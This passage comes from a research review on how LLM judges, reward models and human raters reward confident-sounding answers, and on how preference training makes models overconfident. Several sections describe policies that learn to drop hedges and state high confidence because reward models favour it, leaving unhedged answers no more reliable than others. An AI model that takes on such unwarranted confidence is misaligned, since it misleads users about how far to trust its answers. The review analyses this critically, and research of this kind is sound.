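The low rates for the Skywork-V2 models are surprising, since members of the same family lost between 23 and 31 points of accuracy when Fein and colleagues hedged the right answer. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. JudgeBiasBench uses ordinary chatbot answers instead of one-line ones, and an answer can be toned down without adding explicit doubt. The benchmark also includes a rewritten pair only if a strong judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, still chose the better answer, which left 351 of 500 pairs. This filter removes pairs in which the rewrite changed which answer was better, but it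 also removes pairs in which the tone misled Gemini, so the rates in the table are probably too low.

The test can also overstate bias, because rewriting any text will change some verdicts by chance, and the bias rate counts every change from right to wrong. Over all the biases it was tested on, Skywork-V2-Llama changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.056). A bias rate of 6% or 7% may therefore reflect little real bias.

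Zhou, Huang and colleagues also trained judges to resist these biases. GPT-4o wrote extra bad answers that displayed a misleading feature, such as an assertive tone, and the judge learned to rank the good answer above them. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B had a bias rate of 9.3% after this training, compared with 31.2% after ordinary training. For a judge that writes out its verdicts, built on Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8% when training included the extra answers, and to 20.7% when it didn't. These figures combine all the biases, and the paper gives no separate figure for assertiveness.

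The trained judges may have learned to penalize confidence rather than ignore it. After training, the Llama reward model chose correctly in 83.7% of the rewritten pairs but only 77.2% of the originals. A model that ignored tone would not be expected to do better on pairs designed to mislead it. In the assertiveness pairs, the more assertive answer is always the worse one, so a judge can score well by marking assertive answers down. Pairs with a confident right answer and a hesitant wrong one would show whether this happened, but the benchmark has none.

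### Warning the judge

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge can correct for tone without training. For 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a public set about popular misconceptions, a language model rewrote one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer became emphatic, as in "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously". The right answer was supposed to become hesitant. The judge had to choose the correct one without a reference answer.

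They compared an ordinary prompt with two remedies. One was a warning that confident answers can be false and uncertain ones true. The other, which they call self-debiasing, has the judge check its own verdict for bias and then decide again.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
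| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 made five mistakes in 500, so there was almost nothing to correct. Either remedy roughly halved the other two judges' errors, from 38 to about 20 for gpt-oss-120b and from 36 to about 19 for Gemma. A model that other researchers had trained to detect bias in judges made both of those judges slightly worse.

These results are much better than those in EMBER, but the test is also easier in some respects. TruthfulQA has been public for years, so its answers may have been in the judges' training data, which would make the judges less likely to rely on tone. The rewriting was also uneven. In the paper's own example, the "hedged" answer about hair and fingernails contains no hedge. Yin and colleagues also did not run the judges on the original answers, so it isn't clear how many of the 38 errors the wording caused.

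The gains from the warning have the same weakness as the debiasing training in JudgeBiasBench. The warning is that overconfidence can hide falsehoods, and in this test the confident answer is always false. A judge that marked down every confident answer would do better on this test and worse on ordinary data, where confident answers are often right.

A warning helped less in an earlier study by Lee and colleagues, who told Llama-3-70B that the epistemic markers in an answer might be deceptive. When the model compared two answers and the right one was hedged, its loss of accuracy shrank from 16.5 points to 14.2 with the warning. When it graded single answers against a reference, its loss of accuracy on right answers grew slightly, from 3.0 points to 4.3.

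### Reference answers, size and reasoning

Giving the judge a reference answer does not remove the penalty for uncertainty. GPT-4o lost 19.0 points on correct answers when it had a reference, and 5.0 points when it compared pairs of answers without one. Llama-3-70B lost 3.0 points with a reference and 16.5 in pairs without one. The two parts of EMBER also differ in their questions and format, so this comparison can't show whether a reference reduces the penalty. Testing that would require the same judge to grade the same answers with and without a reference.

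Larger judges are usually less affected, with exceptions. Llama-3-70B was less affected than Llama-3-8B in both parts of EMBER, and the large general-purpose models in JudgeBiasBench had lower bias rates than the small ones. But GPT-4o was affected far more than GPT-3.5-turbo when grading hedged right answers against a reference. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, assertive rewrites swayed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than a 3-billion-parameter one (42.5% against 33.3%), but swayed the larger Qwen model less often than the smaller one (25.5% against 41.0%). The Skywork reward models have only 8 billion parameters but match the best large judges on assertiveness, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues attribute to Skywork's larger and more carefully filtered training data. How a judge was trained may well matter as much as its size.

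The evidence on reasoning is weaker. The same paper concludes that strong reasoning ability makes judges less biased in general. For assertiveness, its three reasoning models have rates between 5.9% and 11.6%, but Kimi-K2, a large model that the paper doesn't count as a reasoning model, has a rate of 9.0%, so size could account for most of the difference.

Asking an ordinary judge to reason before giving its verdict can help or hurt. When Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B write out its reasoning, it lost 7.7 points instead of 16.5 on pairs with a hedged right answer, but 13.6 instead of 3.0 on right answers graded against a reference.

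How a judge reasons may explain some of this. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small judges pairs of summaries with the same content and made one summary more assertive. When the judges gave a direct verdict, the assertive summary's share of wins rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. When they first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, it rose by 8 to 14 points, perhaps because they count an assertive tone as fluency. In a third procedure, the judges wrote notes on each summary with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without revising the notes. The rise was then at most 2 points. Part of this improvement came from the judges declaring more ties, which is the correct verdict when two summaries have the same content.

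## Do human raters prefer confident answers?

Human raters seem to mark down answers that sound unsure, but the evidence suggests they do so much less than many reward models do. In one experiment, crowdworkers missed far more errors in assertive text than in cautious text. In four public preference datasets, however, hedges were only slightly more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones.

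### Errors in assertive text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how people judge a language model's answers. They asked five models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do everyday tasks. Some requests came with an instruction about tone. One told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. Another told it to respond assertively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic well. Two more asked for simple or complex language. The crowdworkers who judged the answers saw the request but not the instruction.

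Three groups of crowdworkers rated the 1,500 answers. One scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked seven kinds of error, and the third rated how assertive and how complex the language was. The researchers also marked errors in 300 answers and treated their marks as the standard. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers found an error, leaving out answers that refused the request. One example of a conflict with the request is a summary that misstates the article.

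| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Conflicts with the request: crowdworkers | Conflicts with the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers marked factual errors most often in the cautious answers and least often in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the reverse. If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary answers, more than half in cautious answers and fewer than a tenth in assertive ones. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

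Using the researchers' own marks as the standard is a weakness. The researchers had designed the experiment and could tell from the wording which answers were meant to sound assertive, so they may have checked those more thoroughly for errors. They acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The sample was also small. The 300 answers were split across five conditions, about 60 each, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is roughly two errors.

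These problems cast less doubt on the finding that crowdworkers overlook errors in assertive answers than on the finding that those answers contain more errors. The crowdworkers marked factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones. If tone had no effect on their marking, the cautious answers would have to contain about three times as many errors, but the researchers found only half as many.

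Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the answers in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language, but the difference was not significant. A learned tone therefore doesn't seem to make raters miss errors the way an assertive tone does.

### Assertiveness and overall quality

Preference training uses judgments of overall quality more often than marked errors. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and ratings of quality, so each accounts for about 46% of the variance in the other. Different people gave the two ratings, so one rater's liking for an answer could not have influenced both.

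The correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness makes an answer seem better or good answers come across as more assertive. The wording of the question strengthens the case for the second explanation. Raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and a clear, well-supported answer is persuasive whatever its tone.

The hidden instructions give better evidence that tone affects scores, because the researchers chose the tone. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and answers written under the cautious instruction scored lowest. The OpenAssistant reward model also ranked hedges last.

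But the cautious instruction changed more than the tone. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and in an earlier experiment with 900 answers, refusing lowered the quality score more than any other error. Even when a model didn't refuse, its answer could become less useful. One model normally gave a recipe when asked how to make sloe gin. Under the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin, explained how ordinary gin is made and suggested asking a friend. A rater could prefer the recipe without objecting to hedging. To isolate the effect of tone, the researchers would have had to give raters the same answers with and without hedges.

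In the experiment with 900 answers, the researchers also estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered the quality score. Factual errors lowered it only a little, much less than refusals did. Part of the reason may be that crowdworkers marked the errors. If they missed most factual errors, the estimate understates how much one lowers the score when a rater notices it.

### Hedges in four preference datasets

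Preference datasets record the choices that reward models learn from, so they offer more direct evidence than an experiment with hidden instructions. Zhou and colleagues looked for hedges and strengtheners in four datasets used to train the OpenAssistant reward model. These datasets cover answers to research questions, summaries, conversations with an assistant and responses to general instructions.

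| Marker | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both differences in the table are statistically significant but small, and they are similar in relative terms. Hedges and strengtheners are both more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones, hedges by 12% and strengtheners by 8%. In 1,000 pairs, about 50 rejected texts and 45 chosen texts would contain a hedge.

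Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters have a bias against doubt but none in favor of certainty. They also compared texts within pairs and found that raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. Those two results would also fit a mild dislike of markers of any kind. But raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than texts with strengtheners, which is evidence that they dislike doubt in particular.

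Such a small preference can't easily explain the reward model's penalty for hedging. If "9% less often" means that raters chose the hedged text 45.5% of the time and the plain text 54.5%, the best-fitting difference in score under the Bradley–Terry model is log(0.545/0.455), or about 0.18 points. The OpenAssistant model's average scores for plain statements and hedges differed by 5.9 points, more than 30 times as much.

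The unfinished sentences in that test probably account for some of the difference. The datasets may also mix non-answers, such as "I don't know", with a harmless "probably" in the middle of a long summary. A reward model could learn a large penalty for the non-answers and apply it to short answers that open with "I think". The overall counts can't show whether this happened.

Hedged texts may also have been worse answers. Zhou and colleagues report no control for quality. In data from Sadi and colleagues, 36.0% of hedged answers were right, compared with 59.8% of unhedged ones. Raters who ignored tone but preferred right answers would therefore tend to choose the unhedged answer when shown a random pair of one hedged and one unhedged answer. If they chose the right answer over a wrong one 69% of the time, and split evenly when both were right or both were wrong, they would choose the unhedged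 answer 54.5% of the time. That reproduces the whole 9-point gap without any bias against hedging. The two studies used different models and questions, so this shows only that quality could explain the result.

Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence from several studies that raters tend to choose the longer of two responses. Longer responses have more room for hedges, so this tendency would put more hedges among the chosen responses and could conceal some dislike of them. To separate the effects of doubt, quality and length, researchers would need pairs of responses that differ only in the hedge.

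One of the four datasets is titled "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", so its rankings may not come from people. The researchers also developed their lists of markers from answers to multiple-choice questions, but in a conversation, "I think" may introduce an opinion instead of expressing doubt about a fact. Counting such cases would blur any real difference between chosen and rejected texts.

Later papers sometimes describe the evidence as stronger than it is. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, write that raters often prefer answers that sound confident whether or not they are correct. For this they cite only Zhou and colleagues, whose counts don't take correctness into account. Lamparth and colleagues cite both papers, along with Hosking and colleagues, when they trace the penalty for hedging to human raters. Ibrahim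 and colleagues collected no ratings, so the three citations provide only two sets of data.

The four datasets also provide little evidence about newer reward models. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million curated pairs. Their developers used both people and AI to curate the data, so some of the penalty in those models could come from LLM judges.

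### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, described to participants two financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities and to think that this adviser knew more. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, meaning that people take confidence as a sign of knowledge. The heuristic works when confident people are right more often, but it fails when an adviser sounds confident without good reason.

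Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished between advisers who are unsure of their own judgment and advisers who say confidently that the outcome is uncertain. In seven studies, 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events, made forecasts and evaluated the advice. They gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but not to those who offered a range, stated a probability or called one outcome "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, participants were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

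Most hedges in tests of reward models are the kind these participants disliked. Fein and colleagues used "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and Hosking and colleagues got cautious answers by telling models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. If raters of chatbot answers respond the same way, they might mark down "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" and accept "It's most likely Canberra". Zhou and colleagues counted all hedges as one class, so their counts can't show whether raters make this distinction.

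However, the findings of the advice studies may not apply to factual questions. Nobody can be certain how a stock will perform, so an adviser who gives a probability may seem honest and well informed. But the capital of Australia is a settled fact, so an assistant that says it is 70% sure the answer is Canberra reveals a gap in its knowledge. A rater who knows the answer could reasonably prefer an assistant that knows it too.

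It also matters whether a study measures how much people like advice or how far they follow it. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance, or relying on a model more than its abilities justify, as a behavior rather than an attitude. One measure they describe is the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate toward the adviser's. Someone who first guesses 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway, for a weight of 0.5. A hedge should lower this weight when the adviser is likely to be wrong, so a lower weight is not a sign of bias. Someone who follows hedged advice less might still rate it highly because it included a useful warning. In the reliance study by Zhou and colleagues, participants who chose to look up hedged answers showed how far they would follow the advice, but they might not have rejected those answers in a preference comparison.

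### When raters can check the answer

Raters may rely on tone mainly when they can't check the facts. That would explain why the human judges in EMBER, who had a reference answer, were about equally accurate on plain and hedged answers, while the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were much more likely to miss errors in assertive text.

Some of the crowdworkers' mistakes don't fit this explanation. A rater can tell that an answer conflicts with the request just by comparing the two. Yet crowdworkers marked such conflicts in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. The figures for cautious answers were much closer, at 8.5% and 14.6%. Spotting repetition requires no outside knowledge either, but crowdworkers found it in 1.2% of assertive answers and the researchers in 10.5%. Tone therefore seems to affect raters' judgments even when they have the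 information they need.

Lack of time is a likely reason. The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was just over £13 an hour. At that rate, a pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the request and both answers, check each answer for seven kinds of error and score its quality. Few could have looked up every claim in a news summary or a set of instructions. So raters may rely on tone even when they could check the facts, if checking takes more effort than they are willing or able to make.

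First impressions may also play a part. In their earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different request. Being irrelevant doesn't make an answer's statements less true, and the researchers told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The raters still marked more factual errors in these answers. An assertive answer may seem more accurate for a similar reason.

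When crowdworkers looked for specific errors before scoring an answer, their quality scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who judged only overall quality. Asking raters to look for errors may help with those they can recognize, but the crowdworkers who looked for factual errors still missed most of them. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters or combining several people's judgments. Combining judgments reduces random mistakes but wouldn't remove a bias that most of the raters share.

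The comparison with EMBER is also limited because its human judges only checked whether answers matched a reference. Raters who choose the response they prefer may weigh tone even when they know which one is correct. A direct test would ask people to choose between hedged and plain answers, with a reference answer for half of them. If the preference for plain wrong answers disappeared in that half, giving raters better access to facts would be a promising remedy. If it remained, developers would have to change the rating instructions or correct the reward model.

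### How training pairs affect a reward model's response to hedges

Researchers can also study the link between ratings and reward models by training a reward model on pairs with a known imbalance in hedging. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* does this by accident. Its control model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, further trained on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers with the politer answer labeled as chosen. The chosen answers contained 37% more hedging words than the rejected ones.

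The researchers then scored 799 new pairs of sound and harmful advice. For each pair, they compared the difference in hedging words with the difference in score. The Spearman correlation was 0.07 before the extra training and 0.26 afterward, so the link between more hedging and a higher score became somewhat stronger. Training on only 1,000 pairs can therefore shift a reward model in favor of hedging.

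The chosen answers were also longer and more polite, so the model may have learned to favor a gentle, reassuring style that often includes hedges. The imbalance was larger than in the human data. In the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, hedges appeared in 12% more of the rejected texts than of the chosen ones. That figure counts texts containing a hedge, not the number of hedging words.

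The higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean that each hedge adds more points, either. The extra training reduced the standard deviation of the score differences from 13.31 points to 2.26. When the large gap between sound and harmful advice shrinks, minor features such as hedging can account for more of the remaining differences. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviation gives a rough estimate of how many points go with a typical difference in hedging, which is about 0.9 before the extra training and 0.6 afterward. By this estimate, hedging came to matter more relative to other features, while its effect in points stayed about the same or fell.

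Whether point differences or the relative weight of hedging matters more for a policy depends on how developers use the scores. If they train with a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model, point differences matter more, so a smaller spread in scores weakens the effect of every feature. If they rescale the scores to a standard spread before training, the relative weight of hedging matters more.

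## Does preference training make models overconfident?

Preference training usually makes a model more confident, though the size of the effect depends on the kind of confidence measured. Token probabilities become less calibrated in most tests, and this can happen even if the reward model has no bias about tone. Models also use fewer hedges and more strengtheners after RLHF. The confidence numbers they give on request change less in ordinary training, partly because the models compared already averaged above 90% beforehand.

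### How training magnifies a difference in score

RLHF maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Averaged over the policy's answers, the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact formula:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

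The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability, π₀, by e^(score/β). It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof takes one step. Solving the formula for r and putting the result into the objective turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when the two are the same.

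Z(x) cancels out when we compare two answers to the same question, so training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. With β at 0.1, each tenth of a point of gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose the starting model hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and the reward model scores the unhedged version of any answer 0.5 points higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an unhedged answer by e⁵, or about 148. The last two rows of the table assume that half of the model's answers are right.

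| | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that contain a hedge | 60% | 1.0% |
| Right answers that contain a hedge | 20% | 0.2% |
| Chance that a plain statement is right | 67% | 50% |
| Chance that a hedged answer is right | 25% | 14% |

Before training, an answer stated without hedging was probably right. Training did not change the model's overall accuracy, but its unhedged answers are now right half the time, the same as its answers overall, so readers can no longer use plain wording as a sign that an answer is correct. Hedged answers are more likely to be wrong than before, but they now make up fewer than one answer in 100. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones by their wording therefore falls from 0.70 to 0.504.

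Under the same formula, training can raise a model's confidence even when tone doesn't affect the reward. Suppose the starting model gives one candidate answer 60% and another 40%, and the reward model scores the first 0.2 points higher. The odds rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the split becomes 92 to 8. If the starting model was calibrated, its first choice is right 60% of the time in cases like this. If the score gap is unrelated to correctness, that answer is still right 60% of the time after training, but the model now gives it 92%.

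The higher confidence could be justified if the reward model were good at recognizing right answers. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by 7.4 is correct if the reward model prefers the right answer to the wrong one 88% of the time. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means that only 55% of raters would be expected to choose the first answer. Dividing the gap by a β of 0.1 treats a 55–45 preference like an 88–12 one. With β at 1, the odds would rise by only about a fifth.

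DPO is derived from the same formula. Solving it for the score gives the log-ratio score that DPO uses, plus a constant that cancels within each pair. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, point out that the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so training on that pair always pushes the gap wider. Disagreement among raters can limit the gap, because pairs with opposite preferences push the scores in opposite directions. If all similar pairs favor the same kind of response, the gap can keep growing as training repeats them.

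The figures in both examples describe the optimum, which real training may not reach.

### Token probabilities

Researchers noticed the loss of calibration early. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large language models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, but policies trained from the same models with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed a similar change on part of MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. GPT-4's probabilities for the four answer letters closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it much less well after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The report doesn't separate the effects of those stages, so the change can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

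The 2022 study also found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the RLHF policies' overconfidence on three different evaluations. A temperature above 1 flattens a model's probabilities. Setting it to 2.5 divides the logarithm of the odds by 2.5, so a model that gives one of two answers 97% would give it 80% instead. The same temperature worked on all three evaluations, which suggests that training had mostly made the original probabilities more extreme while keeping their order.

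Raising the temperature does much less to correct a bias in wording. In the example with the 148-fold change, a temperature of 2.5 would restore hedging to only 14% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones, compared with 60% and 20% at the start. The penalty shifted the log odds of hedging by a fixed amount, and a higher temperature only divides the log odds by a constant, which doesn't remove that shift.

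A single temperature may not be enough to correct even token probabilities. The 2022 study warned that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature can't repair. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that the shift in calibration after RLHF varies, so they predict a separate temperature for each token. Their method improved calibration by 10% to 50% or more over earlier corrections on three benchmarks.

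Letter probabilities work only for multiple-choice questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and math with models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families.

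Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. *SupportCal* (2026) reports the same general pattern on medical exam questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared the base Mistral-7B model with two further-trained versions, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is more direct evidence about preference training than the GPT-4 comparison, because the SFT and DPO versions differ only in the DPO stage.

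Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining and SFT use a proper scoring rule and DPO doesn't. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the text that came next. If a model puts 70% on its answers to two-choice questions but is right 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They then argue, with only partial proof, that pretraining makes such adjustments when they are easy for the model to learn.

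The adjustments in their proof multiply an answer's probability by an exponential factor and rescale, as the optimum of RLHF does, but RLHF determines the factor differently. Cross-entropy training would discourage going from 60% to 92% confidence on answers that are right 60% of the time, because the loss would rise from 0.67 to 1.05. In RLHF, the reward model's scores set the factor, and only the drift penalty keeps the policy near its calibrated starting point.

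The theory allows preference-trained models to be calibrated, and some of the miscalibrated models in the experiments were underconfident. When models reasoned step by step before answering, base models were underconfident on math, and post-trained models were underconfident on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. On those problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many sampled answers differed from it.

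Huang and colleagues counted confident errors at each stage of training by putting 22,267 factual questions to Tülu 3, an open model series whose developers published every intermediate version. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The final training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), scores answers with programs that mark them right or wrong, rather than with a model of human preferences.

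| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% (63 answers) | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, but confident right answers also became almost four times as common. The last column, which accounts for this, roughly tripled. DPO added more confident errors than any other stage, 363 of the extra 789.

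The threshold overstates the model's confidence in its answers. A three-token answer has a probability of only 0.86 if each token has a probability of 0.95. A calibrated model could be wrong on more than 5% of its "confident" answers, so the rise across stages is better evidence of overconfidence than any single figure in the last column.

Huang and colleagues report 10-fold to 35-fold increases in confident errors across five other pairs of base and post-trained models. Those multiples are less dependable because the paper's accuracy figures are inconsistent. In one table, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, while in another it rises on both of the datasets that make up the total. Both tables still show an increase in confident errors.

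They also varied the number of passes over the preference data. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, made 1,615 confident errors before DPO and 1,630 after one pass over the preference pairs. After eight passes it made 2,409, and its accuracy had dropped from 47.6% to 43.8%. So DPO can produce confident errors by itself, as the shape of its loss suggests, but a single pass added almost none to a model that already made many.

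### Wording

Zhou and colleagues made the clearest comparison of wording by counting hedges and strengtheners in answers from models at different stages of training. They used three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model (davinci), one with supervised fine-tuning (text-davinci-002) and one with RLHF (text-davinci-003). They also compared base versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 with the chat versions, which had both kinds of training. The questions came from MMLU, and most prompts asked the model to show how certain it was.

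The base and supervised models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF models did the reverse. In the GPT-3 series, this reversal came with RLHF rather than supervised fine-tuning, but the LLaMA-2 comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

This fits Zhou and colleagues' scores from the OpenAssistant reward model, which ranked plain statements first, strengtheners second and hedges last. A policy trained on such scores should mostly write plain statements, and use a strengthener when the prompt asks for a marker. The nine chat models in the main part of their study behaved much like this. When the prompt didn't ask for markers, only about 5% of answers had one. Across all the prompts that asked for certainty or reasoning, 20% of answers had a strengthener and 14% had a hedge.

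The fit is suggestive, but OpenAI and Meta didn't train their models on the OpenAssistant reward model. The stage comparison also counts markers without relating them to accuracy. If RLHF had made the models more accurate, some increase in strengtheners would be justified.

Zhou and colleagues found that the nine chat models' answers were right 53% of the time when they included strengtheners such as "I'm certain" and 32% of the time when they included hedges, on questions where guessing gives 25%. Answers with strengtheners were therefore more likely to be right, but they were still wrong almost half the time. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges, while Claude-2 was more balanced, and the small models LLaMA-2-7B and Claude-Instant used more hedges. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may use these phrases differently.

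### Stated numbers

Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, two models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a wider range of ratings than their preference-trained versions, which gave mostly high ones. One preference-trained version was trained with DPO and the other with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF.

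They then trained their own policies with PPO and tested them on six datasets. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin, and exceeds it if the model is underconfident in some bins.

| Dataset (before PPO → after) | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Accuracy plus ECE |
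|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 12.2 → 11.0% | 0.861 → 0.884 | 0.518 → 0.502 | 98.3 → 99.4% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 87.3 → 91.1% | 0.093 → 0.068 | 0.607 → 0.651 | 96.6 → 97.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8 → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 0.589 → 0.582 | 92.6 → 93.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.1 → 46.5% | 0.461 → 0.425 | 0.551 → 0.544 | 87.3 → 89.0% |
| Object counting | 48.3 → 49.1% | 0.505 → 0.508 | 0.521 → 0.499 | 98.8 → 99.9% |
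| Professional knowledge | 48.0 → 50.5% | 0.431 → 0.408 | 0.518 → 0.494 | 91.1 → 91.2% |

According to the paper's text, PPO made calibration worse, with higher ECE and lower AUC. For this model, AUC did fall on five of the six datasets, but ECE fell on four instead of rising.

An overconfident model can become more confident and still improve its ECE if its accuracy rises more than its confidence. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 4.6 points and stated confidence by about 1.1 points, so the gap between them shrank by 3.5 points and ECE improved. However, the model's stated confidence became slightly less useful for telling which answers to doubt.

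However, the drop in AUC is weak evidence. AUC fell on five of the six datasets, by less than 0.025 each time, and the table has no margins of error. The average over all six went from 0.551 to 0.545. Even before PPO, the model's stated confidence was of little use for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so AUC had little room to fall toward chance.

Results also varied with the model and the prompt. When Llama3-8B reasoned before answering, both ECE and AUC improved on five of six datasets. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, which alone would have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. Mistral-7B, answering directly, fits the paper's description better because its ECE rose on five datasets and its AUC fell on four. Its accuracy barely changed, so no accuracy gain offset the extra confidence.

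The sum of accuracy and ECE rose in all 18 of these comparisons, by at most 2.3 points, so PPO seems to have made both models state slightly higher confidence. They had little room to go higher, since the sum already averaged about 94% before PPO, when roughly half their answers were right. Most of the overconfidence in the stated numbers was there before the reward model had any influence. A DPO-trained relative of the Mistral model also had mixed results, with higher ECE on four datasets and lower AUC on three.

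Ordinary PPO may also have had a small effect because its training prompts never included a request for a confidence rating. Earlier tests had shown that the reward model could favor high ratings, but the policy was unlikely to write any without being prompted. Leng and colleagues used the same reward model to train another version, adding a request for a confidence rating to a quarter of the single-turn prompts.

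The effect on Llama3-8B was much larger. Averaged over the six datasets, accuracy plus ECE reached 99.7%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary PPO, and AUC fell to 0.506. On TruthfulQA, the model answered correctly 44% of the time, but the sum reached 98.8%. The model was giving nearly every answer the highest confidence rating. For Mistral-7B, the sum rose only from 95.8% to 96.5%.

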